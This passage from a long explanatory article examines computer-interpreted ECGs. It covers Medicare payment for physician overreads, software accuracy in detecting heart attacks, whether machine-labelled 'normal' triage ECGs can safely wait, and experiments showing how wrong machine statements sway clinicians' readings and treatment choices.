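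The manufacturers' manuals also leave the final reading to a physician. However, De Bie and colleagues noted that less experienced physicians increasingly interpret ECGs with the software's help, which the manufacturers did not intend.

### What Medicare pays for

American billing rules treat recording an ECG and interpreting it as separate services. A 1993 law requires Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, to pay for the interpretation separately from the visit, according to *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, published by the American College of Emergency Physicians. The *Kardia 12L Reimbursement Guide 2026*, from AliveCor, a company that sells ECG devices, lists a national average payment of $15.36 for a complete ECG in a doctor's office and $7.01 for the tracing alone, which leaves about $8 for the physician's reading.

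To earn it, the physician must produce an "interpretation and report". Medicare's claims manual, reprinted in Molina Healthcare's *X-Rays and EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients*, distinguishes this from a "review" and asks for a complete written report like one a specialist would prepare. ACEP's *X-Ray - EKG FAQ* (2024) warns members that "ECG normal" is not enough. It suggests covering items such as rhythm, rate, axis, intervals, changes in the waves after the QRS complex, and a comparison with earlier tracings. The insurer Priority Health's *ECG interpretation* policy also asks physicians to note any findings they disagree with and to state that they personally did the interpretation.

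The machine already prints most of the items on ACEP's list, so a physician could write much of a payable report from its output. Nobody checking the claim could tell how long the physician had looked at the tracing.

Medicare normally pays for only one interpretation of each emergency ECG. *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), from the Medicare claims contractor Palmetto GBA, says Medicare intends to pay for the reading used to diagnose and treat the patient. If two physicians bill for the same ECG, the contractor is supposed to pay for that reading, though the American College of Emergency Physicians says it typically pays the first bill to arrive. If only one physician bills, the contractor pays, presuming that the reading was part of the patient's care rather than a quality check.

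For the man who came in with palpitations on a Saturday night, Medicare may pay the emergency physician who acted on his ECG or, if that physician submits no claim, the cardiologist who confirmed it on Monday. It generally pays both only in unusual circumstances, such as when the first physician wants another's expertise on a doubtful finding, so someone else has to pay for a routine second reading.

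### Ten minutes, or the next day

The American Heart Association recommends that every emergency patient with chest pain have an ECG within ten minutes of arrival and that a clinician immediately screen it for a heart attack. The emergency physician does this screening, and the official overread comes later. *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) describes the cardiologists' review at a Canadian hospital as systematic but delayed.

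In an emergency, treatment does not wait for confirmation. A 68-year-old woman with chest pain at that hospital went for an emergency procedure on her coronary arteries after a blood test showed heart damage, and the full cardiology consultation took place the next day. So for the most urgent diagnoses, the physician on duty is effectively the one who checks the machine's reading.

In 2001 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended that physicians complete 500 supervised ECG interpretations to become competent and 100 a year to stay competent. A review of competence research found no evidence for any particular minimum. In 2020 a meta-analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that median accuracy on tests of ECG reading was 42% for medical students and about 75% for cardiologists, with other physicians in between.

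Those scores don't measure everyday accuracy, because test sets tend to contain many abnormal tracings, and most ECGs in practice are easier. The 75% also doesn't contradict the 96% from the European project, which used different tracings and a small group of chosen experts. Still, a rule that requires only "a physician" allows a very wide range of skill.

### Finding a heart attack

Most of the urgency concerns ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack in which the ST segment, the part of the tracing between the QRS complex and the T wave, rises. This often happens when a clot blocks a coronary artery. Heart muscle dies while the artery stays shut, so STEMI calls for immediate catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube into the artery and reopens it.

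Software has long missed many of these patients. Kudenchuk, Ho and colleagues (1991) studied ambulance ECGs from 1,189 people with chest pain, of whom 391 were having a heart attack. The computer identified ST elevation in 202 of the 391 (52%). An expert reader identified it in 259 (66%) and saw none in the remaining third.

A later ambulance study by Bhalla and colleagues, cited in *Diagnostic accuracy of a prehospital electrocardiogram rule-based algorithm for ST-elevation myocardial infarction* (Lai, Lui and colleagues, 2024), tested GE's 12SL program on 100 patients with STEMI and 100 without. The software detected 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms. These results don't quite establish that a reading that doesn't flag STEMI means little, or that one that does can be trusted completely.

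In *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, the most common statements on the ECGs of missed heart attacks were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Neither means that the ECG is normal, so a program can fail to identify 42% of STEMIs and still rarely print "normal" on one.

Finding no false alarms in 100 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain call an ambulance and 50 have a STEMI. The software finds 29 of them. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 28 of the other 950, so about half of its warnings are wrong.

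The program in Hong Kong's ambulances does the opposite, missing few STEMIs but raising many false alarms. Lai and colleagues examined 2,210 ECGs from patients with chest pain, 5.1% of whom had a STEMI according to physicians who read the tracings blind. The software caught 94.6% of these, but only 29.4% of its STEMI warnings were correct. Of the 255 false alarms, 97 came from early repolarisation, a usually harmless pattern in which the ST segment sits high, and 40 from left bundle branch block.

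Ambulance crews there record ECGs but do not interpret them. The machine transmits the tracing to an emergency physician, who mainly helps by rejecting false alarms before the hospital mobilises. With the software in the earlier ambulance study, the physician would mostly be looking for heart attacks that the machine had missed. A meta-analysis cited by Lai and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 85.4% and specificity of 95.4%, which places the average program between these two. After testing seven programs, De Bie and colleagues advised hospitals not to rely solely on the software's "critical result" flags when deciding how to handle suspected heart attacks.

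### The case for letting "normal" ECGs wait

In emergency departments, the narrower question is whether a physician can leave an ECG until she sees the patient if the machine prints "normal". All day, technicians or nurses record ECGs at triage, where staff sort new arrivals by urgency, and take each one to a physician, who stops what she is doing to look at it. *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram* (Noll, Alvey and colleagues, 2018) described a "creep" towards more triage ECGs in response to the ten-minute rule.

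Researchers who favour letting "normal" ECGs skip immediate review would still require a physician to confirm them later. The machine would decide which patients got a human reading within minutes. This could spare physicians many urgent readings. At Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts, the software labels about 40% of triage ECGs "normal" or "otherwise normal" (the second label includes findings like a slow but regular pulse), according to *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2024).

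Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) started the recent debate with *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*. They collected 885 triage ECGs over 16 weeks, and the machine called 222 of them normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 13 of the 222. Two emergency physicians, who knew nothing about the patients, then judged whether the cardiologists' readings would have changed care at triage. They thought care would have changed for one patient, who should have been given a bed immediately. That patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day.

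Deutsch and colleagues later studied ten times as many tracings. They also checked the patients' final diagnoses, which makes their study stronger. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues compared the machine's readings with both the emergency physicians' immediate readings and the cardiologists' later ones.

| | "Normal" ECGs | Cardiologist disagreed | Urgent cases found | Highest urgent or missed-STEMI rate compatible with the data |
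|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 (5.9%) | 1, later found to be well | about 3% |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 74 (3.3%) | none | 0.4% |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 (1.3%) | 3 | 0.8% |

In the Canadian study, two of the three urgent patients were referred for emergency catheterisation. The third was moved to the resuscitation area and had imaging of the coronary arteries the next day. The researchers still concluded that a "normal" label carries a very low risk. Three in 1,051 is low, but it means that care changed for about one in 350 patients even though the machine had found nothing wrong.

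Winter and colleagues (2022) reviewed another 989 patients whose ECGs the computer had read as normal. *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?* (Clay Smith, 2022) reports that cardiologists disagreed with the computer in a clinically important way on 60 of these ECGs (6.1%). Smith was not convinced that physicians could safely skip looking at such ECGs immediately.

Another weakness in the design is that neither hospital made patients wait. Staff at Baystate showed every triage ECG to an emergency physician at once, as usual, and the Canadian study also depended on real-time readings. The results show how often the machine's "normal" agreed with later findings, and the safety of waiting is a reasonable inference from them. Deutsch and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left, and 98.6% went home from the emergency department. A heart attack that another hospital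 diagnosed two days later would not have appeared in their data.

### Why finding no misses doesn't settle it

Suppose a hospital reviews 300 ECGs that the machine called normal and finds no missed heart attack. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the machine missed a heart attack in one of every 100 such tracings, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, which is the usual statistical cutoff for ruling out a rate.

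For other samples with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tracings approximates the highest miss rate that is still plausible. If 100 tracings contain no misses, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 3,000 tracings it could be as high as 0.1%. To show that the machine misses fewer than one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 "normal" ECGs with no misses.

REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs* (2017) points out that Hughes and colleagues needed 379 normal ECGs, all free of emergencies, to bring the upper confidence limit on the rate of missed emergencies below 1%. They had 222. In *Just a few cases that the computer called "normal"*, Stephen Smith, an emergency physician who runs a blog on missed heart attacks, focused on the lower end of their confidence interval and asked, "Would you like to be 97% sure you're not missing an emergency?" That is a little unfair, since the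 study's best estimate was above 99%, although the study could not exclude 97%.

The Baystate sample is much better. By the quick rule, its 2,275 clean tracings mean the true rate could be as high as 0.13%, though Deutsch and colleagues published the more cautious 0.4% in the table. Americans make more than nine million emergency visits a year for chest pain. If the machine read 40% of their ECGs as normal, a rate of 0.13% would mean about 4,700 missed heart attacks a year. The true number may be far smaller, but the study's results are consistent with either a few hundred or a few thousand.

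The rarity of the disease also makes these results look better. Only five of Hughes's 885 triage ECGs (0.57%) showed a STEMI. When so few patients have the disease, nearly every "normal" statement will be correct even if the software is mediocre at finding it, for the same reason that positive statements become unreliable when a condition is rare.

### Blocked arteries with a "normal" label

Jesse McLaren, an emergency physician in Canada, and three colleagues, including Stephen Smith, started with heart attacks in seven years of hospital records, rather than with normal ECGs. *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* (McLaren, 2023) reports that of 394 patients who had triggered the hospital's STEMI alarm and did have a culprit artery, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the machine labelled "normal" or "otherwise normal".

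Emergency physicians recognised six of the 16 from the first ECG. Those six reached catheterisation in a mean of 80 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. The groups are tiny, and the six probably had clearer tracings, so the immediate reading may not explain all of the time saved.

The 16 labels were not necessarily all machine errors, because an artery can close after the first recording. In Hong Kong, the software missed 22 patients who left hospital with a STEMI diagnosis, and in 13 of them the telltale changes appeared only after they reached the emergency department. McLaren, however, argues that 4.1% is an underestimate, because his group counted only patients who triggered the alarm, and many blocked arteries never produce enough ST elevation to do so. He and Smith want physicians to look for "occlusion myocardial infarction", meaning any heart attack from an acutely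 blocked artery, whatever the height of the ST segment.

The two sets of results are compatible. If 100 of 10,000 triage ECGs come from patients with a blocked artery, and the machine labels 4% of those 100 "normal", it misses four people. The assumed 1% is roughly double Hughes's share of STEMIs, to allow for blocked arteries without ST elevation. At Baystate's rate, the machine would label 4,000 of the 10,000 ECGs "normal", and 3,996 of those (99.9%) would come from patients without a blocked artery. A study of 222 ECGs labeled "normal" would most likely include no missed case, and a study of 2,275 would still include none about one time in ten.

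McLaren also objects to the standard of comparison in most of the reassuring studies, which count the machine as right when a cardiologist agrees with it. In *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG* (2025), he argues that they should check whether the patient had a blocked artery. He describes a 50-year-old with an hour of chest pain, a normal first blood test for heart damage, and an ECG that GE's software labelled normal. The emergency physician saw signs of a blockage and sent the patient for catheterisation, which found a 99% narrowing with barely any flow beyond it. A cardiologist who later read the tracing without knowing the outcome called it a nonspecific abnormality.

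The 68-year-old woman in the Canadian study is a more awkward case for those who consider "normal" readings safe, because she comes from their own data. Both the machine and the blinded cardiologist read her ECG as normal, but the emergency physician had noted slight ST elevation, and her final diagnosis was STEMI. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues considered that diagnosis debatable because the first tracing did not meet the formal criteria. McLaren thinks they gave the ECG reading more weight than the condition of her coronary artery.

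He has the better of this argument, since the purpose of the test is to find the blockage.

 

Comparing a machine's reading with a cardiologist's cannot reveal an error that both make. In one of McLaren's cases from 2023, the machine and the overreading cardiologist both called two ECGs taken an hour apart normal, although the patient's main front artery was completely blocked. Checking readings against what happened to the patient can reveal such errors, but it also counts as misses some blocked arteries that left no visible sign on the first ECG.

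Newer software may change the dispute by detecting blockages that conventional algorithms miss. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (2025) reports on 42 patients with blocked arteries and at least one ECG that a conventional algorithm had called normal. A neural network flagged a blockage on the first ECG in 34 of them (81%). The patients were selected because Smith had recognised a blockage on a tracing from each of them, and the study included no healthy patients, so it could not measure false alarms. Smith and two co-authors hold shares in the company that makes the network.

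For now, the choice is how many interruptions to accept for each blocked artery caught. In the example of 10,000 ECGs, the machine labels 4,000 normal, and four of those patients have a blocked artery. If physicians recognise six in 16 such cases, as in McLaren's records, they catch one or two of the four, or about one for every 2,700 "normal" tracings they stop to read. Ken Grauer, who in 1989 hoped the software would give primary care physicians a backup opinion, commented that a trained reader needs less than five seconds for most of McLaren's four cases. But he knew those patients all had chest pain, and he saw their ECGs on a blog about missed heart attacks, so a busy physician will probably be slower and less sure.

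At five seconds each, looking at 2,700 tracings takes under four hours. The larger burden is the 2,700 interruptions, and the triage studies did not count the mistakes they cause. For patients with chest pain, the quick look still seems worthwhile. The case for delaying it is stronger when a blocked artery is less likely, and Tabner, Jones and colleagues designed their pilot study at the Royal Derby Hospital in England around triage patients without chest pain.

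## What readers do when the machine's statement is wrong

A physician who glances at a tracing labelled "normal" sees the machine's answer before she has worked out her own. If she signs a wrong statement, no one can tell from her signature whether the machine misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone. Experiments can separate these possibilities because the researchers know the right diagnosis and can have people read tracings with and without the machine's statement.

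Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. A reader who does examine the tracing can reach the same wrong answer through anchoring, by starting from the printed diagnosis and not moving far enough from it. The two are hard to tell apart when the statement is already on the page. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a radiology experiment that measured them separately. Radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it only after their own reading, they revised a correct impression towards it nearly as often, in 33.9%.

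### Thirty residents and 23 tracings

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave 23 ECGs to 30 residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. Each resident read ECGs both with and without machine statements, and the order of the two conditions was random. Internists who did not know whether the resident had seen a machine statement scored each answer against the findings that cardiologists had listed.

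| | Without machine statement | With machine statement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings read correctly | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 |
| Read correctly, machine right | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 |
| Read correctly, machine wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 |
| Residents agreed with the wrong statement | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 |

(The overall baseline of 48.9% is lower than both baselines beneath it, so the trial must have scored other findings too, presumably ones on which the machine was silent or partly right.)

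The residents did better with the software than without it, but when its statement was wrong, they agreed with it 67.7% of the time. Residents who had not seen the wrong statement made the same error 34.6% of the time (last row), so about half of the agreement in this trial would have happened anyway. Blaming the machine for every wrong statement that physicians sign therefore overstates its influence.

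When the machine's statement was wrong, residents' accuracy was 48.3% and their agreement with the machine's mistakes was 67.7%. These add up to 116%, so they cannot be shares of the same findings, probably because of how they were scored. Accuracy was the share of the cardiologists' findings that a resident named, while agreement was about the machine's mistakes. A resident who correctly reports atrial fibrillation but also accepts a false "old heart attack" from the same printout loses no accuracy. This may be why agreement with wrong statements rose by 33 points and accuracy fell by only 8.

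The fall was also not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This implies a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the data are compatible with a change ranging from a loss of 19 points to a gain of two or three. The evidence for the rise in agreement is much stronger (p < 0.0001). Tsai and colleagues therefore provided strong evidence that residents follow wrong statements, but only weak evidence that following them makes the rest of the reading worse.

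### Nine thousand readings in Brno

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger experiment at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Their readers were 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows in other specialties, such as haematology and oncology, on average in their third year after qualifying. All worked shifts in the emergency department. Each fellow read the same 100 paper ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds, for a total of 9,000 readings. The tracings included 12 with atrial fibrillation or flutter, eight with a paced rhythm and 11 normal ones.

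The fellows read one round of tracings with no suggested diagnosis. In another round they saw a single suggestion, deliberately wrong for half of the tracings, and had to confirm it or write their own diagnosis. Half of the fellows did these two rounds in the opposite order, so that practice would not favour either round. In a final round the fellows saw several suggestions at once.

Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Bias in Medicine*, analysed the same 9,000 readings and reported that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.20% among the cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the other fellows. Bond's conference talk on the data, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (2018), shows that these falls are in percentage points, though people often repeat them without saying so. Cardiology fellows were correct in 84.86% of readings when the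 suggestion was correct and 41.66% when it was wrong, while the other fellows were correct in 86.38% and 27.43%. The relative falls were 51% and 68%.

However, these falls are measured from readings with the correct answer printed on them. They combine two effects, the loss of a correct hint and the harm done by a false one, and only the second comes from being misled by the machine. To isolate that effect, we need to know how the fellows did with no suggestion.

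The regression that Novotny and colleagues published allows an estimate of the fellows' accuracy without a suggestion. It compares the odds of a correct reading under each condition, apparently with wrong suggestions as the baseline, since that is the only condition without its own entry. Averaged over the two groups, the fellows were right in 34.5% of readings with a wrong suggestion, which is odds of 0.53 to 1. With no suggestion the odds were 1.40 times as high, or 0.74 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 42%. The same method predicts 85% for correct suggestions, close to the actual average of 85.6%, so the estimate is probably not far off.

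On this estimate, a correct suggestion added about 43 points and a wrong one subtracted about 8. Tsai and colleagues measured almost the same loss, but here the confidence interval, roughly 5 to 11 points, excludes zero. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because all 9,000 readings came from 30 people. Most of the fall of 43 or 59 points therefore comes from readers not having a correct answer to copy.

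Other research on automated advice has found effects of a similar size. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, cites a meta-analysis of tasks including ECG reading and drug administration, in which wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. By the same measure, Tsai's residents made 19% more errors and the fellows in Brno about 14% more. These effects are real but much smaller than the usual quotation from Bond suggests.

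### Rejecting a statement and correcting it

A reviewer can reject a wrong statement and still not reach the correct diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the cardiology fellows in Brno agreed with it in 30.7% of readings and gave the correct diagnosis in 41.66%. In the remaining readings, about 28%, they rejected the suggestion but did not reach a fully correct diagnosis. The other fellows agreed with 42.3% of the wrong suggestions and rejected about 30% without reaching a fully correct diagnosis.

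The cardiology trainees corrected roughly 42% of the machine's wrong statements, and the other reviewers corrected roughly 27%. A hospital that counted every edit as a correction would have recorded rates of 69% and 58%.

The readers' own doubt was a poor guide to which tracings needed a second look. The fellows rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and a wrong suggestion lowered the average rating by only about a point. It also weakened the already poor correlation between confidence and accuracy, from 0.256 to 0.198 among cardiology fellows and from 0.190 to 0.151 among the others. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether a given reading was correct from the reader's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 58% of the time. Cardiology fellows remained more confident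 than the other fellows even when the researchers scored their readings as dangerously wrong.

### When advice stops helping

Tsai's figures can be turned into a rough break-even point. Suppose a share *w* of the machine's statements is wrong. Correct statements add 15.0 points to the reader's accuracy and wrong ones take away 8.4, so the average change is

15.0 × (1 − *w*) − 8.4 × *w*

The reader gains 12.7 points on average when one machine statement in ten is wrong, and 3.3 points when half are wrong. The average gain falls to zero when *w*, the share of statements that are wrong, reaches 15.0 / 23.4, or about 64%. By this arithmetic, a machine could be wrong more than half the time and still help a resident.

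In the Brno experiment, half of the suggestions were wrong, but the fellows' overall accuracy still rose significantly. With a gain of 43 points from correct suggestions and a loss of 8 from wrong ones, accuracy would break even when about 84% of the suggestions were wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray reading, found a gain of 13.4 points from correct advice and a loss of 4.8 from wrong advice, which puts the break-even share at 74%. The students in that study lost 9.6 points to wrong advice, and their break-even share was 58%.

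These percentages are all rough. If the true loss in Tsai's trial was 19 points, near the top of the plausible range, advice stops helping once 44% of it is wrong. If the true loss was zero, advice never does harm on average. In either case, the machines in ordinary use help on average, since even the most critical recent audit found fault with only 39.5% of tracings.

A larger objection is that the formula counts all errors equally. When 10% of statements are wrong, the machine improves about 13.5 of every 100 readings and makes 0.84 worse. The benefit would disappear if, on average, a worsened reading did 16 times as much harm as an improved one did good. That ratio is plausible for a single pair of cases. A correct statement may help a resident name a harmless delay in conduction, while a false "atrial fibrillation" may put a patient on an anticoagulant for years. But machines also print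 correct warnings of heart attacks that a resident would have missed, and nobody running these experiments weighted errors by their consequences.

### Why following the machine can be sensible

Automation bias surely sometimes comes from laziness, but a resident who distrusts her own reading has a decent argument for going with the printout.

Suppose the machine reads 90% of tracings correctly, a resident reads half correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 tracings, the machine alone will be right on 450 and the resident alone on 50. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds are therefore nine to one that it is the machine. A cardiologist who reads 95% of tracings correctly should usually trust his own reading when he disagrees with the machine, because he alone will be right on 95 tracings in 1,000 and the machine alone on 45.

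The same resident should treat the machine's reading differently when the patient has a pacemaker. If the machine is right on only a quarter of paced tracings, as in the New York audit, then in 1,000 such tracings she will be right and the machine wrong 375 times, and the reverse will happen 125 times. To use the software well, she has to know which kinds of tracings it often misreads, and the printout doesn't include that information.

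A resident who always accepts the machine's statement will be right 90% of the time, much more often than she would be alone, and her patients may be better off for it. But she will correct none of the machine's errors, so her review is not a safeguard, even if the hospital counts it as one.

People and machines often misread the same ECGs. Hakacova and colleagues (2012), in *Computer-Based Rhythm Diagnosis and Its Possible Influence on Nonexpert Electrocardiogram Readers*, had three clinicians without special expertise and two automated systems separately read the rhythm on 500 ECGs. The systems were no more accurate than the clinicians. Where a clinician was wrong, one system was right in 28% of cases and the other in 25%. A non-expert about to misread a rhythm would therefore usually not find the correct answer on the printout. The clinicians did not see the machine statements, so the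 study did not measure how often they would have accepted a correct one.

### Where the new errors fall

An average gain and a crop of new errors can easily occur together, because the gains are spread over the many tracings that the machine reads correctly while the losses fall on the few that it doesn't. Take 1,000 tracings with the mix that Poon and colleagues found in New York. About 80 patients have pacemakers, with three in four machine statements needing revision, and 920 do not, with 7.8% needing revision. Applying Tsai's gain and loss to both groups gives the following:

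| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Readings improved | Readings spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pacemaker (920) | 848 | 72 | 127 | 6 | +121 |
| Pacemaker (80) | 20 | 60 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| All (1,000) | 868 | 132 | 130 | 11 | +119 |

A study of all 1,000 tracings would report that the software raised accuracy by 12 points, and it would be right. Readers of the 80 paced tracings would have done slightly better with the software switched off, and those 80 patients would account for nearly half of the spoiled readings. (The calculation borrows a resident's reaction to all kinds of findings and applies it to rhythm statements, some of which Poon's cardiologists revised only in minor ways, so the pattern matters more than the totals.)

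When a condition is rare, the machine's reports of it can be wrong as often as those of a weak algorithm. In the invented check-up of 1,000 people, the machine reported an abnormal rhythm in 62 and was wrong about 49 of them, or 79%. That is beyond Tsai's break-even point, so the physician reading those 62 reports would do a little worse with the machine's help than without it, although the same software helps her on the hospital ward.

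An incorrect printed statement also makes readers more likely to make the same mistake. Residents reading without one make various mistakes on a difficult tracing, so a colleague has a fair chance of getting right what the first reader got wrong. If two residents in Tsai's trial each independently had a 34.6% chance of making the machine's error unaided, both would make it about 12% of the time. With the statement, each would have a 67.7% chance, and both would make the error about 46% of the time. A real pair would probably make the same error more often than this in both cases, since some tracings mislead everybody. An ordering physician and an overreading cardiologist who read from the same printout are therefore not two independent checks.

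Researchers can directly observe wrong advice changing a correct reading if they ask for an answer before showing the advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts' overall performance improved with the advice, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate.

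### Experiments that report only an average

Several ECG experiments measured the benefit of machine statements without reporting what happened when the statements were wrong. Their results are mostly favourable and useful to hospitals, but they can't rule out the pattern in the table.

The best evidence on specialists comes from *The Impact of Computer-Assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), in which 22 cardiologists read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. With it, they took 28% less time, agreed more often with an expert benchmark and did not make more false-positive diagnoses. The time saved is at the top of the range that GE Healthcare quotes. The false-positive result suggests that experienced readers do not simply copy the machine's false alarms. But it doesn't count diagnoses that readers miss because the machine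 left them out, which is the software's usual error with pacemakers.

Goodacre and colleagues (2001), in *Do Computer Generated ECG Reports Improve Interpretation*, found less benefit among ten senior house officers (junior doctors) in a British emergency department. Each read 25 ECGs with a computer report and 25 without. They made major errors in 18.4% of readings with the report and 22.4% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. The computer's reports contained major errors on only two of the 50 tracings (4%), so the doctors would have made far fewer major errors by copying them.

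Physicians in other studies also rejected correct suggestions, which is the opposite of automation bias. In Brno, the fellows turned down more than one in ten. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) gave 23 physicians at a German university hospital a written diagnosis that was always right, but told them it came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, so one answer in five was still wrong with the correct diagnosis on the screen. Eye tracking showed that the physicians spent nearly the same share of their viewing time on the relevant parts of the tracing with the written diagnosis as without it (about 32% and 31%). The diagnosis improved their answers without directing their gaze to the evidence for it. That is fine when the diagnosis is right, but the experiment did not test wrong diagnoses.

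The largest study, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), is also the hardest to interpret. It recruited 892 people, from medical students and nurses to cardiology fellows. Participants read 30 ECGs with a short clinical description, then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report added. Accuracy improved by 15.1% and each reading took 52 seconds less. Medical students gained the most, at 19.9%, and cardiology fellows gained 10.9%.

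Everyone read the tracings first without the report and then with it. They would probably have been faster the second time even without the report, and perhaps more accurate, because they had already seen each tracing. Some of the software's apparent benefit is therefore probably due to practice. Novotny and colleagues avoided this problem by having half of their readers start with the suggestions. Confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

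Four of the study's authors worked for GE HealthCare, the manufacturer, and Kashou, who runs a teaching business called The EKG Guy, declared research funding from the company. These ties are a reason to want the results broken down by whether the computer was right, although they don't make the finding wrong, and its direction agrees with Tsai's. The company's web page *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation* promotes the study as "first-of-its-kind", but Tsai's randomised trial addressed much the same question about twenty years earlier and included cases where the computer's statement was wrong.

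### A false statement that changed the treatment

All of these experiments score how physicians read the electrocardiogram. A machine's statement can also influence what a physician does next, and one study found that it did so even though the physicians' readings stayed the same.

In *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten presented a short case to 105 residents at teaching conferences. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some included a false computer interpretation of acute ischaemia and the others had no computer interpretation. The residents wrote down their reading and chose a treatment.

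The machine's false statement did not significantly change how residents read the tracing (p = 0.62), but it raised the share who recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a narrowed or blocked coronary artery, from 10% to 30% (p = 0.01). Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the machine's statement and 25% without it.

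The last comparison suggests a possible reason. These residents made the same wrong diagnosis with or without the printout, but its false statement seems to have served as a second opinion that made hesitant readers sure enough to recommend an invasive procedure. Counting an agreeing opinion as further evidence is reasonable if the opinion is reliable, but this one was not.

This finding raises a concern about the overread because the official report records a diagnosis. If a physician writes the same diagnosis with or without the machine's statement but treats the patient more aggressively because of it, an audit of reports will not detect the influence. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies of readings alone underestimate the effect of machine errors. Their evidence supports this, but it comes from one tracing. Ischaemia calls for urgent treatment, and a false "sinus rhythm" might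 not affect treatment as much. The sample was also small, with 105 people split between two groups, so the difference between 10% and 30% amounts to about ten residents.

### How far the results carry over to a hospital

In Brno half the suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than a physician meets on an ordinary ward. This raises the number of errors readers make, but it may also make the readers look better than they are. The fellows got no feedback, but anyone who could read a fair share of the tracings would have noticed that the suggestions were unreliable. A physician who has seen the machine get the last thirty tracings right has less reason to be suspicious. The fellows accepted 30.7% and 42.3% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 67.7% in Tsai's trial. The researchers had also introduced the errors on purpose, and such errors may be easier to spot than a real machine's mistakes,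 which tend to have some basis in the tracing. Flutter with a regular pulse, for example, resembles a fast sinus rhythm.

Most of the subjects were trainees, and there is less evidence on whether wrong statements also mislead the cardiologists who sign the official reports. Novotny and colleagues wanted to test consultants but could not get enough of their time. Brailer's study of 22 cardiologists is reassuring only about false positives. *Painting the black box white* (2022), an ECG-reading experiment at an Italian university hospital, did give specialists wrong advice. Its 44 readers were 25 residents and 19 specialists, and the simulated AI that advised them was right in only 70% of cases. But the experiment was mainly about how readers respond to an AI's explanations.

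*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists by experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. As with Bond's figures, the baseline is accuracy with correct advice rather than with no advice, so these falls overstate the harm. Experience still gave considerable protection, though even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. It is plausible that the same holds for cardiologists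 reading rhythm strips, but that is a guess.

Unlike an ordering physician, the fellows in Brno also read the tracings without seeing the patients. *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* (2021) tested how much a short case description helps. The description improved accuracy slightly overall, and more for residents than for students, but residents gained only about 3 percentage points on abnormal rhythms. Not seeing the patient therefore probably matters less for rhythm errors than for ischaemia, where chest pain changes the meaning of a small shift in the tracing. A short description gives much less information than examining the patient, but the overreading cardiologist often has little more.

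The fellows could also take as long as they liked over each tracing, unlike physicians on a busy shift. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but those who did seemed to move further towards the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure as inconsistent and proposes that the effect may depend on the task.

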